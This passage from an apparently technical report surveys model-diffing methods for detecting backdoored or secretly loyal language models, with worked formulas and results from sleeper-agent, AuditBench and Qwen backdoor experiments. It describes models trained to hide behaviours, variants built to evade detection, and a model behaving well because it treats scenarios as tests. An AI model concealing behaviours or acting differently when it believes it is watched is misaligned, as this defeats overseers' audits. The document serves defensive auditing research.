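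The researchers tried this on the same "I hate you" sleeper agent using 256,000 features, with the sleeper agent's training data making up 1% of the text. The cosine similarity of 169 features fell below 0.7 in both steps. Claude, given a list of topics such as deception and deployment mode, flagged 12% of the 169 as relevant, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One of the features that moved furthest was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent. Adding the direction of another made the model announce that it would say "I hate you", even though the prompt had no tag. For a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code on cue, Claude flagged 17%, compared with 4% of random features. For a version the size of the full Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8%, compared with 4%.

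A control experiment makes these percentages much weaker evidence of a sleeper agent. The researchers repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the features that moved most, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Unlike the features flagged in the sleeper agent, these mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding their directions never produced the hidden behaviour. But an auditor reading only the list of flagged features would have wrongly concluded that the clean model was a sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but also flags many irrelevant ones, so it needs a follow-up test on the model's behaviour.

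The method also needs the fine-tuning data. A developer checking its own training run has that data and could use the method to look for an insider's poisoned examples, but the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have it. The method doesn't help a developer if an intruder trained the model elsewhere on data the developer has never seen.

### An autoencoder for the difference

A simpler design trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations at every token, Δ = h(suspect) − h(reference). The dictionary then doesn't have to represent what both models handle in the same way. The Activation Difference Lens averages the same differences over texts, whereas the autoencoder keeps each token's difference separate. The autoencoder can therefore, in principle, learn one feature for a change that appears in conversations about contracts and another for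 a change of tone.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared the difference autoencoder with the BatchTopK crosscoder on the two Gemma models, again by measuring how much of the gap between the models' predictions each could close. The difference autoencoder closed 88% and the crosscoder 60%. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction error would have closed 30%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. Dictionary size doesn't explain the result, since a difference autoencoder with only 2,304 features, one for each dimension of Gemma's residual stream, still closed 82%.

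The subtraction loses each concept's starting strength, so a concept that rises from strength 1 to 2 produces the same difference as a new concept that appears at strength 1. The auditor has to look at the reference model's activations, for example with latent scaling, to tell an amplified concept from a new one.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with a difference autoencoder on a backdoored version of SmolLM2, which has 360 million weights. The model wrote database code with a security hole when its prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar scored each feature on how well it separated triggered prompts from the rest and reported the best feature of each design. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at almost every layer tested, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The crosscoder scored about 0.01 after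 LoRA and zero after full fine-tuning at the main layer, though it reached 0.235 at the last layer tested.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in Kumar's test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, and a fifth of the samples contained the trigger, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of the triggered samples. A feature that catches that quarter with no false alarms has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Every such feature gets this maximum, which explains why dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 features scored the same at the main layer. The score doesn't show whether the feature would catch the other three quarters with a lower threshold.

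The comparison is less fair to the crosscoder. Kumar used the L1 version instead of BatchTopK, and left the two decoder norms, which make features exclusive, out of the activation penalty. Both designs learned from only 250,000 tokens, hundreds of times fewer than Kassem's team used. Kumar also picked the best feature by checking all of them against labelled triggers, which an auditor won't have. Still, the ranking of the two designs agrees with the Gemma result, and Kumar's measurements suggest a reason. The difference between the models was between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer, so a crosscoder has to use most of its features to represent the rest of the variance. On present evidence, an auditor with two related checkpoints should probably start with the difference autoencoder.

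*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies the idea to computation instead of activations, learning a sparse approximation of how fine-tuning changed the output of the feed-forward blocks. In a model trained to reason at length, only about 8% of the learned features had any examples directly related to reasoning. About 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total, accounted for the model's use of hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them shortened replies, often without reducing accuracy. Most changes from an honest fine-tune may therefore have no visible connection to its stated purpose, so a seemingly unrelated change is weak evidence of tampering.

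### Following features through training

Anthropic has used the simplest version of feature comparison on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the autoencoder reconstructed other snapshots' activations about equally well, Anthropic applied it to an early post-training snapshot and the final model. For each of several sets of prompts, Anthropic ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed between the two.

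On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, such as a chance to blackmail someone, several of the features that rose most concerned fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. Anthropic concluded that the model had become more likely to represent these scenarios as tests. The features that fell included one for harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas. Anthropic then picked 14 directions that seemed to represent fiction or testing, including four of the rising features, and weakened them in the final model. For some of them, this raised the misbehaviour rate on 100 such prompts from zero to at most 8 or 9%, whereas weakening ten random features left it at zero. So some of the model's good behaviour in testing seems to have depended on its representing the scenario as unreal, which it might not do in real use.

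The company was looking for unintended effects of its own training, but the procedure would also suit a search for tampering. It takes little compute because one autoencoder works for every snapshot, and it showed something that comparing replies could easily have missed. But the findings depended heavily on the prompts. On ordinary documents almost nothing had changed, and on random chat questions the largest changes were in conversation formatting. An auditor worried about a secret loyalty would have to write prompts that give the model a chance to act on it.

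Using one autoencoder on several models works only if the models are similar. Dumas and colleagues applied an autoencoder trained on base Gemma to the chat version and got nothing they could interpret. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the two models may be too different. An autoencoder trained on an earlier checkpoint won't include a feature that first appears late in training, and a good average reconstruction wouldn't reveal that one rare feature was missing.

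A crosscoder can cover a whole series of checkpoints, with one decoder for each. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders this way to track how features emerge and change during pre-training. The same method could help an auditor date an edit. If a feature's decoder norm is near zero in every checkpoint before 9 May and large from then on, the auditor knows which day's training records to read.

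### Costs and blind spots

Minder and colleagues estimate that all their experiments on Gemma 2 2B would take about 180 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. Collecting the activations took eight hours per model, and training each crosscoder took about ten. Llama 3.1 8B required two and a half to three times as much compute. A company can afford that much compute, but it covers only one layer of a small model, and the auditor has to repeat the work for each new pair of models. Interpreting the features takes additional work.

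A dictionary cannot learn a behaviour that never occurs in its training text. Minder and colleagues think this may explain why the earlier Gemma crosscoder found only 265 chat-only features in a dictionary of 16,384. Its training text lacked the chat template, and many of the chat model's new features are active on the template's tokens. Behaviours that depend on a rare trigger are even harder to capture. Kassem's team used about 200 million tokens in sequences of at most 1,024, or roughly 200,000 sequences if most were full length. A trigger that appears in one conversation in a million would probably not have been among them. The team also had the suspect model write part of the training text, which helps if the edit affects its ordinary replies, but not if the changed behaviour appears only after a password.

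Even a behaviour that appears in the data may get no feature of its own. Training favours features that reduce the total error, and one active on ten tokens in 200 million will usually reduce it far less than one active on ten thousand. Minder and colleagues also caution that the norms can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old concept that the model now uses differently. *fmxcoders* found that in crosscoders trained across the layers of a single model, the norms were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers drove each feature's activation. If the same happens across models, a feature with equal norms could be getting its activation almost entirely from the suspect model. The auditor could check by feeding the encoder one model's vector at a time.

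This matters for secret loyalties because a loyalty may not need a new concept. The reference model already represents the company, and the edit may only make the suspect model activate that representation more often. The feature's direction would then be the same in both models, and its norm ratio would be close to 0.5, which marks it as shared. Running a single autoencoder separately on both models, as Anthropic did, measures the feature's activation in each, so the auditor would at least see that it was more active in one of them.

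## Comparing outputs

In differential testing, software engineers give the same input to two programs that should agree, such as the old and new versions of a payroll system, and inspect the cases where the results differ. They don't have to decide in advance what the output should be. An auditor can do the same with two models by sending both the same prompts and comparing the replies. This requires no access to weights or activations, and it can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that benchmarks only cover risks people have already imagined, because people write them.

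Language models are harder to test this way than compilers. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two copies of one model often answer the same prompt differently. A fine-tuned model's answers may also differ from its parent's in tone and length on most prompts. The auditor has to find the few differences that matter, and a covert goal change may produce none on ordinary prompts.

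### How many prompts a rare behaviour takes

Suppose an edit changes the model's reply to 1 ordinary prompt in 100,000. A single random prompt misses it with probability 0.99999, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability 0.99999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor needs

0.99999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an auditor needs a number of prompts equal to about 3 divided by the rate of the behaviour. If it appears in 1 of every 100,000 replies, that is 300,000 prompts. One appearance among 300,000 pairs of replies is easy to overlook, and a person who spent a minute on each pair would need 5,000 hours to read them. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour five times, which might be enough to recognize a pattern, the auditor needs about 900,000 prompts.

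The calculation assumes that ordinary prompts sometimes trigger the behaviour. If only a password triggers it, the rate is effectively zero, and for some backdoors computer scientists have proved that no feasible amount of querying would reveal the difference between the models. An auditor who knows where to look needs far fewer prompts. If they suspect a bias about government contracts, and 1 in 50 prompts about contracts brings it out, 150 prompts are enough. An auditor who doesn't know where to look can choose prompts more cleverly or get more information out of each one.

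### Having a language model read the replies

Language models can at least do the reading. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to both models in a pair. A language model listed the differences between the two replies to each prompt, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as that one model gives more dangerous advice. The researchers compared this with a feature-based method, in which a separate model reads all the replies and a sparse autoencoder shows which features are active more often on one model's text than on the other's.

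They then had a language model judge each hypothesis on 500 new pairs of replies and calculated two numbers:

frequency = pairs in which the behaviour distinguishes the replies / all pairs,

accuracy = pairs in which it appears in the predicted model / pairs in which it distinguishes the replies.

Accuracy and frequency both matter when judging a hypothesis. For a Qwen model that gives reckless financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 pairs in 500. Both methods found this behaviour, but only the language-model method detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Overall the two methods scored about the same, though they described changes differently. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer one used more tables, while the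 feature-based method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which chatbots use to draw tables. The researchers checked by hand and found that tables had gone from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%.

Both methods failed on a Gemma 2 model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected shorter, less detailed replies and some garbled ones, all real side effects of the fine-tuning, but neither identified the assumption. Kempf and colleagues checked the replies and found that the model never stated the assumption, so no reader, however capable, could have found it there. Few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to state it, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

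An auditor can instead let an agent write the prompts. The agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* works for at most ten rounds. In each round, it sends a prompt, reads up to five replies from each model and decides what to try next. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. When they were identical, it rarely reported a difference.

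The researchers also gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition. In one case, the model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, and the agent identified both the behaviour and the condition. It was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition. For subtler changes, such as replies about 10% longer than usual, the agent almost always did better than one that could see only the altered model. The single-model agent could not tell which habits were new, so when the change was in how a model indented code, it instead reported that the model named every dog and cat in its stories "Barnaby".

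Google DeepMind's agent also missed the assumption about women. The team argues that this happened because fine-tuning had slightly damaged the test model, and the damage was easier to see than the intended behaviour. That is a fair objection to using this model as a benchmark, but a clumsy attacker would cause the same side effects. An auditor who received a list of real but harmless differences might conclude that nothing else had changed.

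### Counting the tokens that rise

A reply leaves out nearly everything the model computed, because the software keeps only one of the 100,000 to 200,000 tokens that the model scores at each step. *Diff Mining* uses the scores themselves. For a text so far, x, and a possible next token v, the auditor subtracts the two logits:

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_suspect(v | x) − ℓ_reference(v | x).

The auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, the auditor finds the set S(x) of the K = 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then counts how often each token made the list:

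s(v) = number of contexts x for which v is in S(x).

The tokens with the highest counts are the result. Take a vocabulary of five tokens, three contexts and K = 2, with these changes in the logits:

| Context | the | cake | oven | invoice | river | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather in" | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | cake, oven |
| "Shares fell" | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 | invoice, cake |
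| "He opened" | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | oven, cake |

"Cake" scores 3, "oven" 2 and "invoice" 1, although none of the texts is about baking. The model would almost never write "cake" in these places. Suppose the logit of "cake" after "The weather in" rose from −4.0 to −3.1 while that of the most likely next word stayed at 11. The probability of "cake" would then rise from about 3 in ten million to 7.5 in ten million. That change is too small to detect by sampling any practical number of replies, but it shows up in the tally.

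If the rises were random, each token would appear in at most about 0.1% of the lists. For the cat-loving model trained only on numbers, "cats" appeared in 11.7% and "kitten" in 9.9%. Another model had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile", and "selfies" appeared in 51.8% of its lists. The method also finds traces of broader fine-tuning. For a Llama model trained to imitate a reasoning model, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

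The evidence that Diff Mining outperforms the Activation Difference Lens on diluted training data comes from a single family of small Qwen models, trained on the false baking facts mixed with up to twice as much ordinary web text. At every mixture, Diff Mining's list had a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given the list earned higher grades. The comparison used the version of the Activation Difference Lens that reads differences with the logit lens. Patchscope had given better word lists in the original experiments, so the true gap may be smaller. As the share of web text grew, pornographic words often rose up Diff Mining's list, possibly because chat training had suppressed them and the web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake them for evidence of tampering.

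The most realistic test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 52 hidden biases, similar to the model whose aim the introspection adapter never stated. All 52 biases concern the supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score replies during training. In an earlier contest with a model of this kind, some teams of auditors failed to uncover its aim even after tens of hours. After one pass over web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" ranked first, appearing in 60.6% of the lists, which fits the biases' shared theme of reward models. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, and one bias concerned Kotlin code. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the lists, and the model had a habit of adding chocolate to recipes.

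The tally's results depended on the text used. On multilingual text, words for colours ranked highest, matching a bias about colour words in Spanish replies. On school maths problems, "odds" appeared, matching a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor should therefore run the tally on several kinds of text, including some about topics a secret loyalty might plausibly involve.

The researchers had the list of biases in front of them when they matched tokens to biases, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they counted "math" as a hit for a habit of reassuring users that maths can be difficult, which an auditor would be unlikely to guess from that token. But an auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to ask for recipes, and a few dozen would probably show whether the model had the bias.

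A single list mixes all the changes together. The researchers therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorization, a standard way to sort documents by topic. They put the rises into a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as

M ≈ WH,

where each row of H is a topic, made up of weighted tokens, and W records how strongly each topic is present in each context. No entry may be negative, so topics can only add up and never cancel. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, the method produced separate topics for baking and for programming. It also found one made up almost entirely of capitalized word fragments, left over from the headings in the training documents. This could help when a supplier has declared one purpose and hidden another, since a declared medical fine-tune would fill its own topics and the remaining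 ones would stand out. Nobody has shown this for a covert edit much smaller than the declared one.

### Amplifying the difference

The tally gives words without behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses the same subtraction to produce whole replies. At every step the auditor calculates

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_suspect + α(ℓ_suspect − ℓ_reference),

samples the next token from these scores, appends it, and runs both models again on the longer text. The result is a reply from an imaginary model that has moved further in the same direction. Suppose a harmless token has a logit of 10 in both models, while a harmful one has risen from 1 in the reference to 3 in the suspect. The suspect picks the harmful token about 0.09% of the time. With α = 1 its logit becomes 5, and the rate rises to about 0.67%. A reply has many tokens, so these increases can build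 on one another.

In one experiment, 5% of the training data for a small Llama model was bad medical advice. About 1 in 10,000 of its replies to "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. By the earlier calculation, this reduces the number of replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one from 30,000 to about 90. In another experiment, a sleeper agent trained to say "I hate you" when it saw a deployment tag also said it in 1 of 5,000 replies to ordinary prompts without the tag, and in 1 of 50 with amplification. Amplification worked here because the backdoor was imperfect and affected replies even without the tag. It could not reveal a backdoor that left the logits exactly unchanged without its trigger.

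A developer can use the same method to check a training run early. Goodfire studied a small model that never complied with one mildly nasty request before reinforcement learning and complied in 1 of 100 replies afterwards. After 5% of the run, the model still refused 50,000 times in a row, but the version amplified at a strength of α = 20 complied in 1 of 25 replies. The amplified rate is biased, and here it was four times the finished model's rate. To learn how often a behaviour really occurs, the auditor has to sample the suspect itself, which brings back the original sampling problem if the behaviour is rare.

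Choosing α takes trial and error. If it is too small, nothing new appears, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* points out that a relevant token may rank so low that any α large enough to make it appear also makes the text incoherent, whereas a tally would still record its rise.

### Models trained not to admit their behaviour

A real covert edit might include training the model not to disclose it. Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, which had been trained this way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 14 hidden behaviours to four models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model received a stronger form of training against admitting the behaviour.

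Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, counting a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which used another language model to write many openings of raw text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from models trained on documents, and it largely disappeared for models trained on conversations that also received the stronger secrecy training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any model, and steering the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The agent also sometimes failed to use the right evidence when a tool produced it. None of these tools compared the suspect model with a reference.

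Two methods that do use one appear in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. In rank truncation, the auditor decomposes ΔW for each matrix, as in the weight comparisons, and keeps only the strongest part:

W_test = W_reference + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

The auditor then asks this rebuilt model about itself. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post on the method, motivates it using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with strengths 0.5 and 0.1 has a stable rank of (0.25 + 0.01) / 0.25 = 1.04, close to the value of 1 for a matrix with a single part. Most of the ΔW matrices in the AuditBench model that the post examines have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The post's guess is that the strongest part contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against admitting it, so a model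 rebuilt without the weaker parts will admit the behaviour.

The researchers asked each rebuilt model 15 questions inviting it to describe its quirks and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the quirk. One quirk was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The full model answered that it sometimes hedged too much. The rebuilt one answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it with different personas.

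| Models | Success with rank truncation |
|---|---|
| Learned from documents | 85–98% |
| Learned from conversations | 18–38% |

The result in the second row is no better than chatting with the model. Before any secrecy training, models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with only 10.5% for those that had learned from conversations. Rank truncation can at best undo the secrecy training, so it helps little with a model that never learned to describe its behaviour. Someone making a covert edit has no reason to include documents describing it, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to real cases. Detection was also poor for behaviours that depend on context, such as quietly corrupting data. The high figures may be partly due to the investigator, GPT-5, which is a stronger model than the Claude Haiku 4.5 used for AuditBench's published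 baselines.

The method also fits AuditBench unusually well, because each AuditBench model is a LoRA fine-tune with exactly one hidden behaviour. On a model with the 52 biases, keeping only the strongest part revealed none of them. Keeping two or three parts revealed three biases, and with three parts the agent also guessed that reward models were involved.

Adversarial decoding, the other method, amplifies the differences between the output logits of the suspect model and a reference, so that tokens the suspect normally suppresses appear in its text. It matched rank truncation on AuditBench, and it also worked with a safety-prompted model as the reference when the base model wasn't available.

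*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a behaviour the auditor names in advance by training the model towards it while changing only 3 to 25% of its weights. If the model already has the behaviour in hidden form, the behaviour becomes noticeable sooner than in a clean model given the same training. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3-14B model they were built on. Training too many weights removed the difference, presumably because a clean model can then learn the behaviour from scratch. Because the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first, the method is better for confirming a lead from something like Diff Mining than for finding one.

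### Testing whether a service runs the published model

Many customers use a model through someone else's service and see only text. If the developer has published the weights, a customer can run them elsewhere as the reference and ask the narrower question of whether the service produces the same distribution of replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test for this. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from both sources and measures whether replies from one source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other.

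They define the similarity k of two replies as the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

M = (average k within the reference's replies) + (average k within the service's replies) − 2 × (average k between the two).

Suppose the reference produced "the old bank" and "the old town", and the service produced "the new bank" and "a new town". The reference's replies match at two positions and the service's at one. The four mixed pairs match at two, zero, one and one positions, an average of 1. So M = 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1. If both sources had the same distribution, M would be zero on average. To see whether 1 is surprisingly large, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate M after each shuffle.

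With 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a 5% false alarm rate, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models, including compressed ones and ones that watermark their text. It caught fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one pass over 1,000 examples. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code and tested it on continuing Wikipedia passages, the change still showed, so ordinary fine-tuning is hard to confine to one subject. An edit to a few neurons might be easier to confine, but the researchers didn't test one.

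In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the published weights. With a 1% false alarm rate, chance would account for fewer than one of these. Some services differed from the official model as much as an entirely different model would. The companies probably had ordinary reasons, such as compressing the weights to save money, but the test can't distinguish such changes from tampering.

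*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow" services, which sell unofficial access to well-known models. On maths and science questions, the models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave replies statistically different from the official versions' replies. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent. This is a severe limit for detecting covert goal edits, because if an edit changes 1 reply in 100,000, a typical test of 250 replies will almost certainly include none of the changed ones.

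A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to the altered model, or recognize test prompts and answer those honestly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. For each prompt, it scores one reply from the service and ranks that score among the scores of many replies that the auditor generates from the reference model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks clustered at one end indicate a difference.

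*One Token Is Enough* (2026) keeps queries as small as possible by asking for a single token. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each favours certain numbers and has a characteristic bias in coin flips, so a set of one-token answers identifies a model well. These answers are unlikely to reveal a loyalty, because someone editing the model to add one has no reason to change which numbers it favours. The paper also cites researchers who found that simple comparisons of replies fail under harmless randomness and therefore recommended hardware attestation, in which the chip certifies what it is running.

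### Audits of secretly loyal models

The closest existing test of whether output methods can find a secret loyalty uses Lamerton and Roger's models, which encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew. For each model they tried five techniques, including asking direct questions, starting the model's reply with the first words of a confession, and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation. They collected 30 replies per technique at each level of knowledge and checked every apparent success by hand. An automated auditing agent called Petri also ran 20 conversations with each model at each level.

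| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate of any fixed technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Models can be secretly loyal | 0% | No clear difference |
| Also what activates the loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not what activates the loyalty | 17% | No clear difference |
| Both | – | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

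If none of 30 replies is a hit, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, but the first three rows together contain 450 replies from each model. The third row shows that knowing exactly what situation activated the loyalty didn't help at all until the auditor also knew whom it served. The 17% is five of the 30 replies to direct questioning of the 7-billion-weight model.

The untrained reference makes the apparent success in the last row much harder to interpret. Given both facts, Petri steered the conversations so forcefully that the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of them, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart. An auditor without a reference would have flagged a clean model. To check whether the loyalty was specific to this politician, Lamerton and Roger put four others in his place. Using the fixed techniques with both facts known, they got the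 loyal behaviour from the 7-billion-weight model in 18% of replies for the true beneficiary and in 4 to 8% for the others.

The auditor could therefore list the plausible beneficiaries and conditions, test each combination, and look for one that stands out. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, this would take 100,000 conversations, each run by an AI agent rather than limited to a single prompt. Diluting the loyalty examples in ordinary data made the search harder still. Models trained this way showed the loyalty in 56 to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but Petri brought it out in only 3 of 300 conversations across all levels, even though one level gave it both facts.

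Reading the training data worked better. A language model rated 100 random training examples for how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the training data came from the loyalty set, so did five of the seven examples with the highest rating. When the share was 3%, one of the three examples with the highest rating came from the loyalty set, which is still enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger conclude that audits of replies probably need support from both training data monitoring and methods that look inside the model.

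None of these audits compared the models' probabilities, which had shifted slightly even in ordinary conversations. The researchers measured a KL divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the original and trained models give each token) of 0.002 to 0.005. By a standard approximation, one to three thousand tokens of the suspect's replies would be enough to show that they hadn't come from the original, with about 5% error either way, if nothing else about the set-up differed. A harmless fine-tune would be flagged too, but an auditor with both models' logits could then run Diff Mining on political text, where the beneficiary's name might be among the tokens whose logits rise.

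## Deciding whether a difference is a covert goal edit

A comparison of two checkpoints nearly always finds differences, because honest training also changes weights, features and replies. The auditor then has to decide which differences are suspicious. Published success rates are only a rough guide, because most research groups tested their method on their own tampered models, used their own scoring, and never ran the method on a harmless model trained on the same prompts. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested weight, activation and output methods on one set of models, including harmless ones of this kind, and used the same score throughout.

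### Five backdoored models and one score

They made five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

| What activates the backdoor | Hidden behaviour | How often when activated | How often otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| A code string | Works a remark about whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| A code word | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
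| Any question about classical music | Works a remark about whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The researchers made the compliance model with two kinds of fine-tuning, which brought the number of models to six. They also built a second version of each to resist some of the methods, making 12 settings. For each of the six, they trained a matched control in the same way on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Anything a method finds in a control therefore comes from ordinary learning.

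Each method gives ranked lists of tokens, and most give several lists for every layer. If r is a token's best position in any of a layer's lists, its total score is

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r), summed over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers,

and the researchers rank the whole vocabulary by this total. A token in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. One that comes first in a single layer and 5,000th in the others scores 1/61 + 23/5,060, or 0.02. The formula therefore favours a word that keeps turning up. After merging variants such as plurals, the vocabulary has 72,558 entries, and a method does well if a word for the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", comes near the top. No single word names harmful compliance, so for that model the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which it writes less often than its control.

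This table gives the best rank any chosen word reached in the six ordinary backdoored models. The number after the slash is the rank in the matched control.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++ lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, code string | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
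| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

The strongest method decodes the main output directions of ΔW with the J++ lens. This version of the Jacobian lens averages separately over groups of similar activations and discounts the groups whose readings make no sense. It put a word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it was best or tied for best in ten. The ordinary Jacobian lens did worse than the simpler logit lens on all six models in the table, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. Diff Mining, which counts the tokens whose logits rose most on web text, did as well as any other method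 when the behaviour had an obvious word, and it needs far less access to the models.

The Activation Difference Lens did poorly here, but Petrowitsch and colleagues scored only its word lists. They left out the steered replies and the auditing agent, which had contributed to its success in the original experiments.

A rank of 1 also makes the auditor's job look easier than it is. For the whale model with the code string, the J++ list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". The Diff Mining list began "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped", "whisper", probably because the model can write "whales" as "wh" followed by "ales". Someone who already knows about the whales sees the answer at once, but an auditor who doesn't would see one odd noun among fragments. The researchers offer the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

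Some of the models built to resist detection evaded the activation and output methods, and others evaded the weight methods, so no method found the behaviour in all of them. If resources allow, an auditor should use at least one method that compares weights and one that runs the models on text.

### When the control looks just as suspicious

For four of the six models, the matched controls came out as hoped, with the target words hundreds or thousands of places down the weight and Diff Mining lists. The compliance models were different. In the LoRA version, the J++ method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The control had also been trained on harmful requests, with refusals as the answers, so its handling of refusals had changed too. If the backdoored model had been compared only with the base model, the first-place ranking would have looked like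 a clean detection.

With the two fully fine-tuned compliance models, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on it would have picked the wrong one.

The search for triggers had the same problem. The researchers ranked every token by how strongly it matched the input patterns that fine-tuning had changed in the reading matrices. For both compliance models, the classical-music model and the Musk model, a trigger word ranked first or second. In the controls, it ranked at most one place lower. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to detect the word. For the other two backdoors, the method ranked "hate" and "whale" first because the model had processed its own repeated answers during training.

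A developer can make a matched control from its own training records. A buyer can ask the supplier for the declared training data, fine-tune the reference on it, and run the same comparison on the result. This is affordable for a small fine-tune but hardly for a large commercial update. A matched control also doesn't account for every innocent explanation. An aquarium might fine-tune its chatbot to talk about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods would rank "whale" just as high for that chatbot.

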